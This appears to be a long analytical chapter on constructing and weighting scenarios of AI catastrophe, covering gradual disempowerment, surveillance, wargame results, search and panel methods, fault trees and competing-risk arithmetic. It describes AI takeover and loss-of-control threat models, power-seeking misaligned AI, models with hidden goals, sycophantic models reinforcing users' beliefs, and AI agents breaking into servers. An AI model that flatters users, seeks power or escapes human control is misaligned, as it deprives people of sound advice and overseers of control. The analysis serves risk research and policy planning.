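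An expiry date on a ban is little help if enforcement has silenced everyone who would oppose renewing it. The all-monitoring world government in *60+ Possible Futures* could maintain its ban on AGI research this way. A pathway to stagnation may therefore pass through a surveillance state, and a writer who treats the two as unrelated will miss when the ban became irreversible.

### When beliefs stop changing

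Moral and intellectual development could also stop without a ban. AI models learn from what people write, people ask the models for advice, and the next models learn from what people write afterwards. If the models mostly repeat opinions people already hold, those opinions become harder to change with every round. Researchers have simulated a loop of this kind.

If most people in 1850 had relied on an AI trained on the books and newspapers of the time, most of those who asked it whether women should vote would have heard the answer they already believed, argued confidently and well. A campaigner for women's suffrage would have had to win over people who could go home and ask an AI that would patiently argue the other side.

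Some present tendencies point in this direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* discusses sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and reinforce their assumptions. It also suggests that early choices about training data and rules may leave "foundational imprints" on later models. People may be reluctant to question a system they are fond of, and the paper cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI-generated text on the internet could also make future models harder to train.

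None of this shows that beliefs are becoming fixed. Companies and countries train their models to give different answers on political questions, so the world might not settle on one set of beliefs, though each group could still get stuck with its own. Some people also resist when they feel they are being told what to think, so an AI that lectured its users might drive them towards new ideas.

A society would cross the threshold when new ideas reached too few people to affect what later models learned. Nobody has a good way to measure that, but a scenario writer can say where new ideas would still come from, such as universities, religious movements or countries with different AI, and what would have to happen to each before moral change stopped.

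### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. With its steps written out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes better than human experts in one field after another. Whoever replaces people with it saves money or gains an advantage, so the replacement continues even if nobody wants people in general to lose influence.
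3. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated content pushes aside human work and may exploit human weaknesses. The state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for voters.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. People without economic weight have less influence over the state, which then has less reason to protect their place in the economy.
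5. Eventually people are, in the paper's words, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and they have lost the means to reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening that of people.

Step 5 needs a more precise threshold, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers one way to define it. The paper treats control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to find out what is going on, make decisions and act on them. People can lose this ability without AI gaining it.

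Suppose a parliament votes to tax the companies that run the country's AI. The tax office can't audit those companies without using their systems, ministers rely on the same systems to predict the tax's effects, and switching them off would stop pensions and wages. Parliament can still set the goal, but it can't achieve it. By contrast, a town that no longer understands its automated traffic lights has lost control of the lights, but it still controls its traffic policy if it could replace them within a month. The threshold therefore depends on whether people could take back the work they have handed over, and the share of work that AI does is only a rough guide to that.

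### Would people go along with it?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, criticises this account as implausible because every development strengthens the next and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. It makes the same criticism of a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic trouble and other harms accumulate until society collapses.

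Historical cases of workers resisting new technology include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in their industry. The people who now stand to lose their jobs are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

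The expectation of powerful AI could also cause a political conflict before anyone has built it, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run that ruins a healthy bank. The paper calls this reaction a *social singularity* if it becomes strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI.

Public conflict would split the smooth path into several branches. A government might give in and protect certain jobs or share out the profits from AI. According to the paper, this is more likely in the European Union, which has a tradition of labour protection. A protest movement might stop AI development altogether, or the government might suppress the movement, which could entrench the existing order for decades. Society might also divide between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost out because of it. Different countries could take different branches,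 so the outcome might never be global in the way Kulveit and colleagues expect.

The objection is convincing that resistance is missing, but less convincing about whether resistance would succeed. Machine-breaking did little to stop mechanisation, and the paper concedes that its direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, but they assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. The Chinese evidence somewhat supports that assumption, since police AI reduced the effect of conditions that favour protest, though only by a fraction.

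The order of events probably matters more than the amount of anger. Strikers have power while their employer needs them, and activists can build a movement more easily before the police can follow every member. An early backlash is likely to make the path branch, but if the backlash comes after the jobs have gone and the monitoring is in place, the smooth version becomes much more believable.

The paper says it doesn't offer a full procedure for building scenarios. A modeller could start by adding at least one opposing force to each loop. In the camera example, suppose each round of buying would be 10 per cent larger than the last, so that the number of cameras grows without limit. If public opposition blocks a fifth of each new round, each round is only 88 per cent as large as the one before, and the total levels off at about 830, even though the opponents never win a vote to remove a camera.

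### Why slow pathways are hard to date and disprove

The table leaves out slowdowns in AI progress. Its thresholds and early signs are suggestions, and for frozen beliefs they are little more than guesses.

| Pathway | Loop | Threshold | Early sign | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance state | Unrest or fear leads to monitoring, which supports better AI and discourages opponents | Opponents can't organise a campaign for repeal unseen | Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Fair while courts and opposition parties are independent; poor afterwards |
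| Stagnation through a permanent ban | Enforcement creates supporters of the ban and drives away the experts who could end it | Nobody is both willing and able to lift the ban | Governments renew the ban without reviewing the evidence | Good with an expiry date and open debate; poor if lifting it requires unanimity |
| Stagnation through frozen beliefs | People learn from AI that learned from their earlier opinions | New ideas reach too few people to influence later models | Users' opinions become more alike and change less | Good while people have independent sources of ideas; unknown afterwards |
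| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people, who then have less power to resist further replacement | People can't take back the work they handed over | Governments can't audit or replace the AI in essential services | Declines as human skills and alternatives disappear |

These thresholds are much harder to date than a coup. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of a government's work today, and people lose the ability to take it back at 80 per cent. If the share grows by 5 percentage points a year, they reach that point in 12 years, and at 3 points a year, in 20. But nobody knows that the threshold is 80 per cent. If it could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent, the range widens to between 8 and 23 years, even assuming steady growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that events could follow a gradual pathway for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it, and that even the participants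 in revolutions often fail to see them coming.

Slow pathways are also harder to disprove. If nothing like Agent-4 exists by the end of 2027, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the timing. But if people still run their governments in 2035, a believer in gradual disempowerment can reply that the process is gradual. A lack of protest might mean that people are content or that monitoring works, and large protests might mean that people are losing power or that they still have some. An account that fits all of these observations doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

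The writer can reduce this problem by stating in advance what would count against the pathway. For gradual disempowerment, it might be a government that takes an essential service back from AI, against the wishes of the companies that run it, and keeps it working for five years. For the surveillance state, it might be heavily monitored cities where new opposition groups keep forming and winning elections.

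## Finding missed pathways and selecting a varied set

A team can only write the pathways it has thought of, and rereading its own list won't reveal the gaps. For example, a reader outside the group noticed that *AI 2040* may leave out a government takeover of the AI companies. Analysts can look for such gaps more deliberately by having people act out the future, having a program search for every outcome that a set of events allows, or asking an AI model to stand in for a panel of experts. Any of these methods can produce more pathways than a minister will read, so the team then has to choose a few, and a careless choice can leave out the new pathways the search found.

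### Acting out the race

Avin's survey of ways to explore AI futures favoured realistic role-play and led directly to a game called *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, for example Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among projects on a fixed "technology tree". Teams commit to their choices before seeing each other's, and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's military, cyber and "soft" power and often a roll of the dice. The top of the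 tree is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls the dice to find out whether it is safe.

Several teams often reach this point in the same final turn. Each team rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to make the ending bad. In quite a few games, the side that has fallen behind attacks the leader to prevent deployment, and in a few, players have used nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly are rare. When teams make one, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply, and usually at least one team cheats.

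In almost every game, the facilitators also gave the deploying team an explicit chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the arguments for doing so. Someone writing a scenario alone can easily make a company wait, but a player who waits has to give up winning, and their rival may not wait. This makes scenarios in which a company prudently waits look much less believable.

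The game is less helpful for pathways that depend on domestic politics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns, including espionage, arms races, blocs and fights over computer chips, but none concerns a surveillance state or stagnation. Players also often objected to scenarios in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators wonder whether the players were being realistic or just couldn't imagine it, and mention the East India Company as a precedent.

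No team represents voters, a court or a parliament. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may add an extra check to stand for opposition in Congress. An analyst interested in authoritarian capture could have players represent voters, courts and legislatures. The designers tried other teams in early versions and found that those without advanced AI, or direct authority over it, had little to do and rarely affected the result. The same might be true in the real world, but one would also expect this result from a game about a race.

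### Why 43 games don't give frequencies

The totals for each ending can't simply be treated as probabilities, because they partly reflect the game's rules. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players weren't typical either, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and most groups came through word of mouth. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, ruled on the players' actions and later wrote the paper. They filled in the standard record form for only 17 games.

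Even if none of this were true, 43 games would be too few to reliably reveal unlikely pathways. A pathway with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any one game would be absent from all 43 about 11 per cent of the time (0.95⁴³), and one with a 2 per cent chance would be absent about 42 per cent of the time. So a pathway that never came up may still be worth writing. But a single appearance is enough to show that players with understandable motives can reach its outcome by steps that a facilitator accepted.

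AI players could play enough games to estimate how often different outcomes occur in them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, notes that models can play thousands of games. But it also found systematic differences between models, so the frequencies would depend on which models played.

They would also depend on who makes the rulings. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a way to isolate that effect, using a seven-role exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the scripted runs, every role's moves are fixed and an AI adjudicator rules on them, so two runs can differ only because of the adjudicator or the dice. Human facilitators could do something similar by ruling on recorded moves from each other's games.

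### Searching for every reachable outcome

*Polyscene*, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues that found eight combinations of wars among six countries, replaces the players with a list of possible events. For each event, the analyst writes down what must be true before it can happen and what it changes. The analyst also sets the starting situation, the drivers and a *budget*, the maximum number of events in a story. The program then returns one story for each combination of driver values it can reach within the budget.

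A simplified version of Shell's oil problem shows how this works. The drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region is at war, which gives four possible outcomes. The program leaves out the one Shell expected, a united cartel in a region at peace. Limited to three events per story, it finds two others. In one story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. The program misses the fourth outcome, a divided cartel in a region at war, because that story takes four events.

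The program also rejects stories that don't make sense. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to something done to the actor, or prepare for a step that does one of these. A war or accident that leads to nothing doesn't count as part of a story.

The test on real countries started from the situation on 1 January 2021, which a script extracted mostly from the previous week's news. It covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs, none of them at war at the time. The analysts defined 65 types of event and set a budget of five. In the eight resulting stories, five of the pairs go to war. Three of those five fought within the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, did not, and neither did any of the ten pairs left at peace in the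 stories.

Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have included all three real wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have done better than random, and the researchers already knew what had happened when they chose the countries and wrote the rules. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

The stories are also less accurate than the outcomes. On the program's route to the Russian invasion, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. When limited to five events, the program couldn't produce the war in Ukraine and the war between Iran and the United States at the same time, as happened in June 2025. That combination appears only when the limit is seven, by which point the number of outcomes has risen from eight to eleven.

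The second test, on shipping routes, shows more clearly what such a search can miss. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. It missed the factory stoppages a month later, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which exceeds the search's limit of five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could capture the stoppages, but by their own count a limit of six or seven adds no new outcome for Suez.

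For the Panama Canal, the program correctly found that ships would divert, but got the cause and the response wrong. The real cause was a drought, and Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail. In the program's scenario, the canal was blocked, and ships went around South America because the program's inputs didn't include a railway.

Using this method for AI would raise the same two problems. A coup might take four or five events, but gradual disempowerment takes hundreds of small ones. A low limit on the number of events would therefore exclude it, and the results would wrongly suggest that all the dangers are sudden. The analyst could get around this by treating "most ministries come to depend on AI" as a single event. A missing event is harder to fix. If the list doesn't include a president nationalising AI companies to enforce a treaty, the method can't produce the pathway from *AI 2040*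 to authoritarian capture, however high the limit is.

The program also keeps only one story per outcome. If a coup and a slow takeover both leave voters unable to remove their rulers, the program returns only the one it finds first. To see both, the analyst has to add a driver that distinguishes them, such as whether power changed hands in a single year.

### Panels of simulated experts

An AI model can also suggest the drivers and events. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used one language model to play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel chose 15 drivers with three possible values each, giving more than 14 million combinations, and scored how the drivers affect each other for a cross-impact balance. After 10,000 simulated runs, a second panel of ten stakeholders, also played by the model,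 narrowed the candidates to four pathways and then to one.

The method is quick and cheap, and it produces more than 250,000 words of transcripts that anyone can check. The experts had instructions to argue and not to agree too soon, but they had to reach a consensus on every item, and the same model generated all five opinions.

This matters a lot when the aim is to find pathways that others have missed. Suppose each of five experts has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of a particular unusual pathway. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all think alike, the chance stays at 30 per cent however large the panel is. A simulated panel is probably somewhere in between, but Ross and Ross don't measure where. They mention that a different AI model could play each expert. That should help, though models trained on much the same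 text may miss many of the same pathways. A team could check by counting how many new pathways each extra model adds, and by comparing the combined list with one that people wrote without AI.

The German study's selection rules excluded pathways with large sudden shifts that lacked a credible story, and those that improved and then slid back. Its stakeholder panel also had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050. These rules are sensible for finding a plan that Germany might want to follow, but in a search for bad AI futures they could exclude pathways that involve a coup, or a treaty that works for ten years and then collapses.

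### Measuring how far apart scenarios are

Once there are too many pathways, a common way to pick a varied few is to measure the distance between their driver scores. The simplest measure adds up the differences on each axis. If scenario A has scores a₁ to a₆ and scenario B has scores b₁ to b₆, then:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₆ − b₆|

The distance between two scenarios is the sum of their differences on each axis. The Government Office for Science uses six five-point axes, so the greatest possible distance is 24. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, are 9 apart. They have the same capability score, differ by 2 on each of distribution, security, adoption and labour displacement, and differ by 1 on cooperation.

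| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | – | – | – | 8 |

Suppose a minister has time for three of the scenarios. One rule is to maximise the smallest gap between any two, which selects Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, all at least 12 apart. Another is to maximise the sum of the three gaps, which replaces Open Frontier with Slow Burn and raises the total from 38 to 40. The first rule is usually safer, because a set can have a large total even when two of its scenarios are nearly the same.

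Small changes in the scores can change which scenarios are closest. The headings in the British report give Slow Burn 4 for security and Augmented Growth 5 for cooperation, but the written descriptions of the charts put these scores at about 5 and 4. Those two changes alone make Slow Burn and Augmented Growth the closest pair, at a distance of 7.

The choice of axes has a larger effect on the distances. Adoption and labour displacement, which used to share an axis, account for 7 of the 13 points between Slow Burn and Transformation Economy. A team that kept those two on one axis and split cooperation instead would get different distances between the same scenarios.

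### Similar causes, opposite outcomes

Distance between drivers measures how much the causes of pathways differ, but it can be a poor guide to their outcomes. Two invented pathways to authoritarian capture, scored on the British axes, illustrate this. In the first, a few officials use very advanced, obedient AI to seize power. In the second, a ruling party uses cheap, ordinary AI to replace awkward officials and flood the media, until elections no longer threaten it.

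| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Slow capture with ordinary AI | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

They are 15 apart, further than any published pair except Slow Burn and Take-Off, yet both end with rulers whom nobody can remove. The coup is only 5 from Take-Off, which ends in loss of control. The British axes leave out accountability, so the coup is at distance zero from a future in which Congress prevents it by dismissing the same officials in time. A program told to avoid near-duplicates would delete one of these two futures at random, although only one ends in dictatorship.

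The published set has a milder case of the same problem. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, and both rules for choosing three scenarios drop Transformation Economy. But it is the only British scenario that shows the early stages of gradual disempowerment. People in it still approve the big decisions but override AI less and less.

### Choosing by outcome or by how a policy fails

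Another method sorts the scenarios by outcome and takes one from each class. For the British set, this keeps Take-Off for loss of control, Transformation Economy for gradual disempowerment and Open Frontier for misuse and conflict. *Polyscene* similarly treats two stories as different only if they end differently on the chosen drivers. The weakness is that one story has to represent every route to its outcome. If the slow capture is the only example of authoritarian capture, readers may conclude that they have years to respond.

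Selection by policy failure starts from the decision instead. Suppose a British department wants AI agents from an American supplier to run benefit payments. In Slow Burn, the agents aren't reliable enough to work without regular checks, so the savings are small. In Open Frontier, criminals and hostile states attack the system faster than the department can defend it. In Transformation Economy, the agents work well, but only two suppliers are left and the department can't do without either. In Take-Off, the agents may have hidden goals. The plan does fairly well in Augmented Growth, apart from shortages of computing power.

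The department would keep the four scenarios in which the plan fails for different reasons. It might drop Augmented Growth, which both distance rules had kept.

| Way of choosing | Scenarios kept | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between drivers | Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Take-Off | Different endings with similar causes |
| One per bad outcome | Open Frontier, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Different routes to the same ending |
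| Different failures of one plan | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Futures that matter only to other plans, or in which this plan succeeds |

Choosing by failure is the most useful method for a department that already has a plan, but it takes the most work, because somebody has to test the plan in every candidate future before discarding any. The resulting set also suits only that plan, so a department with a different plan, such as a ministry of defence, would need another set. If the plan fails in every scenario in the set, officials can't see what they would lose by abandoning it, so it is worth adding back one scenario where it succeeds.

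For a general set, the team should probably start with outcomes. It can choose one pathway to each bad outcome, then add a second wherever stopping that second pathway would require a different safeguard, as with the coup and the slow capture. Distance is most useful at the end, for choosing between candidates that are otherwise equally good.

### What four or five scenarios leave out

A set that covers the five bad outcomes defined earlier, one future from the residual class and one good future for comparison has seven scenarios, or nine if authoritarian capture and stagnation each need two pathways. A team that stops at five has to leave out four of the nine, and it will be tempted to drop the ones that are hardest to dramatise, such as frozen beliefs.

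Small sets also tend to show each danger alone. The Government Office for Science warns that the real future will mix elements of its scenarios or move from one to another. Five scenarios allow 20 such moves, and a reader who studies each scenario separately will miss them all. For instance, a surveillance system built in a mild future like Slow Burn might still be running when AI progress picks up again and a less scrupulous government takes office. Among the six countries, overlapping wars were also harder for the program to find than single ones.

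Ministers can still work with four or five futures, as long as the rest stay available to the people who draft and test the policy. Ross and Ross have their stakeholder panel record why it rejected each candidate pathway. A team that publishes a set of futures could do the same in an appendix, with a line on each omitted future saying whether the team thought it impossible, thought it too similar to another, or left it out only to limit the number.

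## Attaching probabilities to several pathways

Once a team has chosen its futures, somebody will ask how likely each one is. The team may reasonably refuse to answer, but otherwise it has to work out how the steps of each pathway combine and whether one bad outcome would prevent another.

### Whether to give numbers at all

Neither of the two teams whose scenario sets appear above attached probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 report because, it argues, more data and calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered including likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there, without ranking the futures by probability.

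The British scenarios would also be hard to assign probabilities to, because they can combine and don't cover every possible future. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the earlier set, leaves out largely benign futures by design. Giving each of its five scenarios a 20 per cent chance would leave no probability for any other future.

A detailed story is also almost certain not to happen exactly as written. It therefore makes more sense to ask for the probability of a class of futures, such as loss of control by 2045, than for the probability that a committee votes 6–4 in October 2027 to keep using a suspect AI system.

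Scenario planners have a long tradition of refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios. According to Millett, the first planners at Shell and at the consultancies SRI International and GBN were adamant that it should never be done. Millett wonders whom they were arguing with, since very few analysts had tried it.

The main argument for attaching probabilities is that users will supply their own anyway. Shell's managers did so when they treated the middle of three scenarios as the best guess. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities, and the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would have to guess the odds themselves, with less knowledge than the scientists had. How to describe such uncertainty to decision-makers became an important debate within the IPCC, according to an editorial essay by Lempert,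 Nakicenovic and colleagues.

The EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) argues that the lack of probabilities strongly limits the usefulness of climate scenarios. Policymakers can't tell a remote possibility from an immediate danger, and investors can't price an asset without weighting its possible future earnings by their probability. Advanced AI has no equivalent to the decades of market data that users of ordinary financial scenarios can consult, so readers who have to guess the probabilities will probably guess badly.

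Who the readers are also matters. Companies usually write scenarios for a few known people with similar outlooks, as Parson (2008) points out, whereas climate scenarios have a much wider audience. A planner at Shell could sit down with a manager and correct a bad guess about how likely a scenario was, but the writers of a public report on AI can't do that with their readers.

Even a good probability estimate may be of little use by itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend estimating the event's probability separately for each action the government might take.

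This suggests, as a rough rule, that a workshop meant to widen people's thinking can do without probabilities, but a government choosing between policies that reduce one danger and increase another needs them. The government makes that trade-off even if nobody writes the figures down.

### Chains and alternatives

A pathway happens only if all of its steps happen. If it has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the pathway's probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Many people find this surprisingly low because every step looked likely.

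Each step's probability has to be its chance of happening *given that all the earlier steps have happened*. For example, a company that has skipped its safety tests is more likely than most to ignore a whistleblower later. An analyst who estimates each step separately will miss this and get a probability for the whole pathway that is too low.

The number of steps also depends partly on the writer. If someone divides the same pathway into ten steps and still gives each one a probability of 80 per cent, the probability of the whole pathway drops to 11 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. The finer steps should have higher probabilities, but people don't reliably adjust for that.

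Different pathways to a bad future are alternatives, and one of them is enough. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens depends on how they relate to each other:

| Relationship between the pathways | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |
| They exclude one another | 10% + 10% + 10% | 30% |

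Pathways might happen together if they all follow from one event, such as the theft of a powerful model. They exclude one another if, for example, each ends with a different person as the world's only ruler. An analyst who doesn't know how the pathways are related can still say that the total probability lies between 10 and 30 per cent.

For the same reason, closing off one pathway may reduce the overall risk by less than that pathway's probability suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that blocking an essential step in a pathway can reduce the risk from that pathway, but that any claim about the overall risk requires examining the other pathways and any weaknesses they share.

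### A fault tree, a chain and an attempt to count everything

A *fault tree* combines chains and alternatives in one diagram. It starts from a disaster at the top and works down to the causes. An AND gate means everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one thing below it is enough. Engineers have long used fault trees to study accidents in nuclear power stations.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for AI. At the top is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that grew out of a self-improving "seed" system. Six conditions must all hold:

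- Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
- Somebody builds the seed system.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Further down the tree, the seed system could have a new design, emulate a whole human brain, or come from some "other" source. Barrett and Baum put catch-all nodes like "other" in several places so that they don't have to assume their list is complete. To emulate a brain, somebody has to scan it, translate the scan into a digital model, and then run the model.

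The tree has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Some invented ones show how it would work. Give the new design a 40 per cent chance, each of the three emulation steps 50 per cent, and the "other" source 5 per cent. Emulation then has a chance of 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If the three routes are independent, the chance that somebody builds a seed system is:

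1 − (0.6 × 0.875 × 0.95) = 50%

A ban that completely prevented brain emulation would reduce this to 43 per cent. The reduction is only 7 points, although emulation had a 12.5 per cent chance of producing a seed system, because another route would have produced one anyway in some of those cases.

The tree also includes possible interventions, such as boards that review risky research. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to each route, because the boards may work better on some routes than on others. The boards might easily notice a large, dedicated project but miss an AI that emerged from existing networks. But if they depend on the same budget or law, they could fail on every route at once, and the calculation above would no longer hold.

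This tree has diverse causes but only one outcome, so it falls short as a model of several bad futures. It also assumes, for the sake of analysis, that humanity losing control over its own destiny isn't in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who counts loss of control as a bad outcome would need a different event at the top of the tree, and authoritarian capture and stagnation would each need a separate tree.

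The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a single chain in a well-known report on power-seeking AI, written in 2021. His six steps, with his probabilities for each by 2070, were:

| Step, given the ones before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, plans ahead and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
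| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do very serious damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who estimated the same chain of probabilities got results that differed by a factor of about a million. A tenfold disagreement at each of the six steps is enough to produce that gap. Readers can see from the chain where the reviewers disagree, which they couldn't see from a single overall number. But the 5 per cent covers only this pathway. It leaves out an AI-assisted coup, for example, because the AI in a coup does what the people controlling it want.

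A 2023 model was meant to classify and count every kind of AGI catastrophe. The first step was to estimate their total probability. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 38 per cent chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying these gives a 17 per cent chance of such a disaster caused by AI. Dividing that by a 65 per cent chance that somebody develops AGI by 2070 gives a 26 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

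The model then divided the 26 per cent among 16 types of world, according to whether competition was intense, AI progress was sudden, one system was dominant and the AI was aligned. For each type, it estimated how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity could recover. Catastrophes with no chance of recovery came to about 12 per cent, divided almost equally between loss of control and other causes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI had made more likely. If that is right, a study that modelled only loss of control would miss about half of the catastrophes from which humanity could not recover.

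The figures are single guesses without ranges. Dividing by 65 per cent assumes that no AI catastrophe could come from weaker AI, or from AGI that arrived after 2070, so 26 per cent is probably too high given the forecasts it is based on. Because those forecasts concern mass death, the total does not obviously cover a dictatorship or a lasting halt in moral progress that kills few people.

### When preventing one outcome leaves room for another

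Some bad outcomes rule out the rest, at least for a long time. A world that has permanently lost control of its AI can't later fall to a human dictator. Statisticians call such outcomes *competing risks*. Only the first to occur counts, so preventing one raises the probability of the others. Medical researchers face the same problem when a cure for heart disease lets more people live long enough to get cancer.

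Suppose the world faces three such outcomes over the next 20 years, at constant yearly rates of 2 per cent for loss of control, 1 per cent for authoritarian capture and 1 per cent for stagnation. All of these figures are invented. The combined rate is 4 per cent a year, and the chance that one of the three happens within 20 years is:

1 − e^(−0.04 × 20) = 55.1%

Each outcome gets a share of this in proportion to its rate. Loss of control accounts for half of the combined rate, so it gets half of the total. If somebody then finds a perfect solution to loss of control, and the other two rates stay the same, the combined rate falls to 2 per cent:

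| | All three risks | Loss of control removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 27.5% | 0% |
| Authoritarian capture | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Stagnation | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Any of the three | 55.1% | 33.0% |

Removing a 27.5 per cent risk has reduced the total by only 22 points, because in some of the cases where loss of control would have occurred, the world falls into capture or stagnation instead before the 20 years are up. Capture has therefore become more likely, even though nobody has done anything to encourage it.

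The effect increases with time. Over 100 years at the same rates, the total is 98 per cent, and loss of control accounts for 49 points of that. Removing it lowers the total to 86 per cent, a reduction of only 12 points. A study with one bad ending would report a much larger reduction, because it would treat everyone saved from loss of control as safe.

Policies can also change the other rates. Suppose the solution to loss of control requires a single closely guarded project, which doubles the rate of capture to 2 per cent a year. The total chance of a bad outcome over 20 years is then 45 per cent, of which capture accounts for 30 points. The policy reduces the total by 10 points instead of 22. If it tripled the rate of capture, it would not reduce the total at all.

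Constant rates are a simplification. Much of the danger may fall in the few years when AI first becomes able to replace researchers, soldiers and officials, and the risks may rise and fall together. The calculation also suits only outcomes that are very hard to leave, which excludes a surveillance state that voters might still dismantle or a faction might take over.

### What experts say when surveys ask about each pathway

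Analysts need probabilities for each pathway, but most surveys cover only AI catastrophe as a whole. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett were among the first to ask about separate pathways. In 2021, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they contacted answered their survey. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence, a gradual loss of influence to AI systems, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely.

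Because of that wording, the answers give each pathway's share of the total risk, not its probability. If a respondent assigns misuse a 20 per cent share and thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the implied chance of a catastrophe through misuse is 2 per cent. For a respondent who gives the same share but puts the overall chance at 50 per cent, it is 10 per cent.

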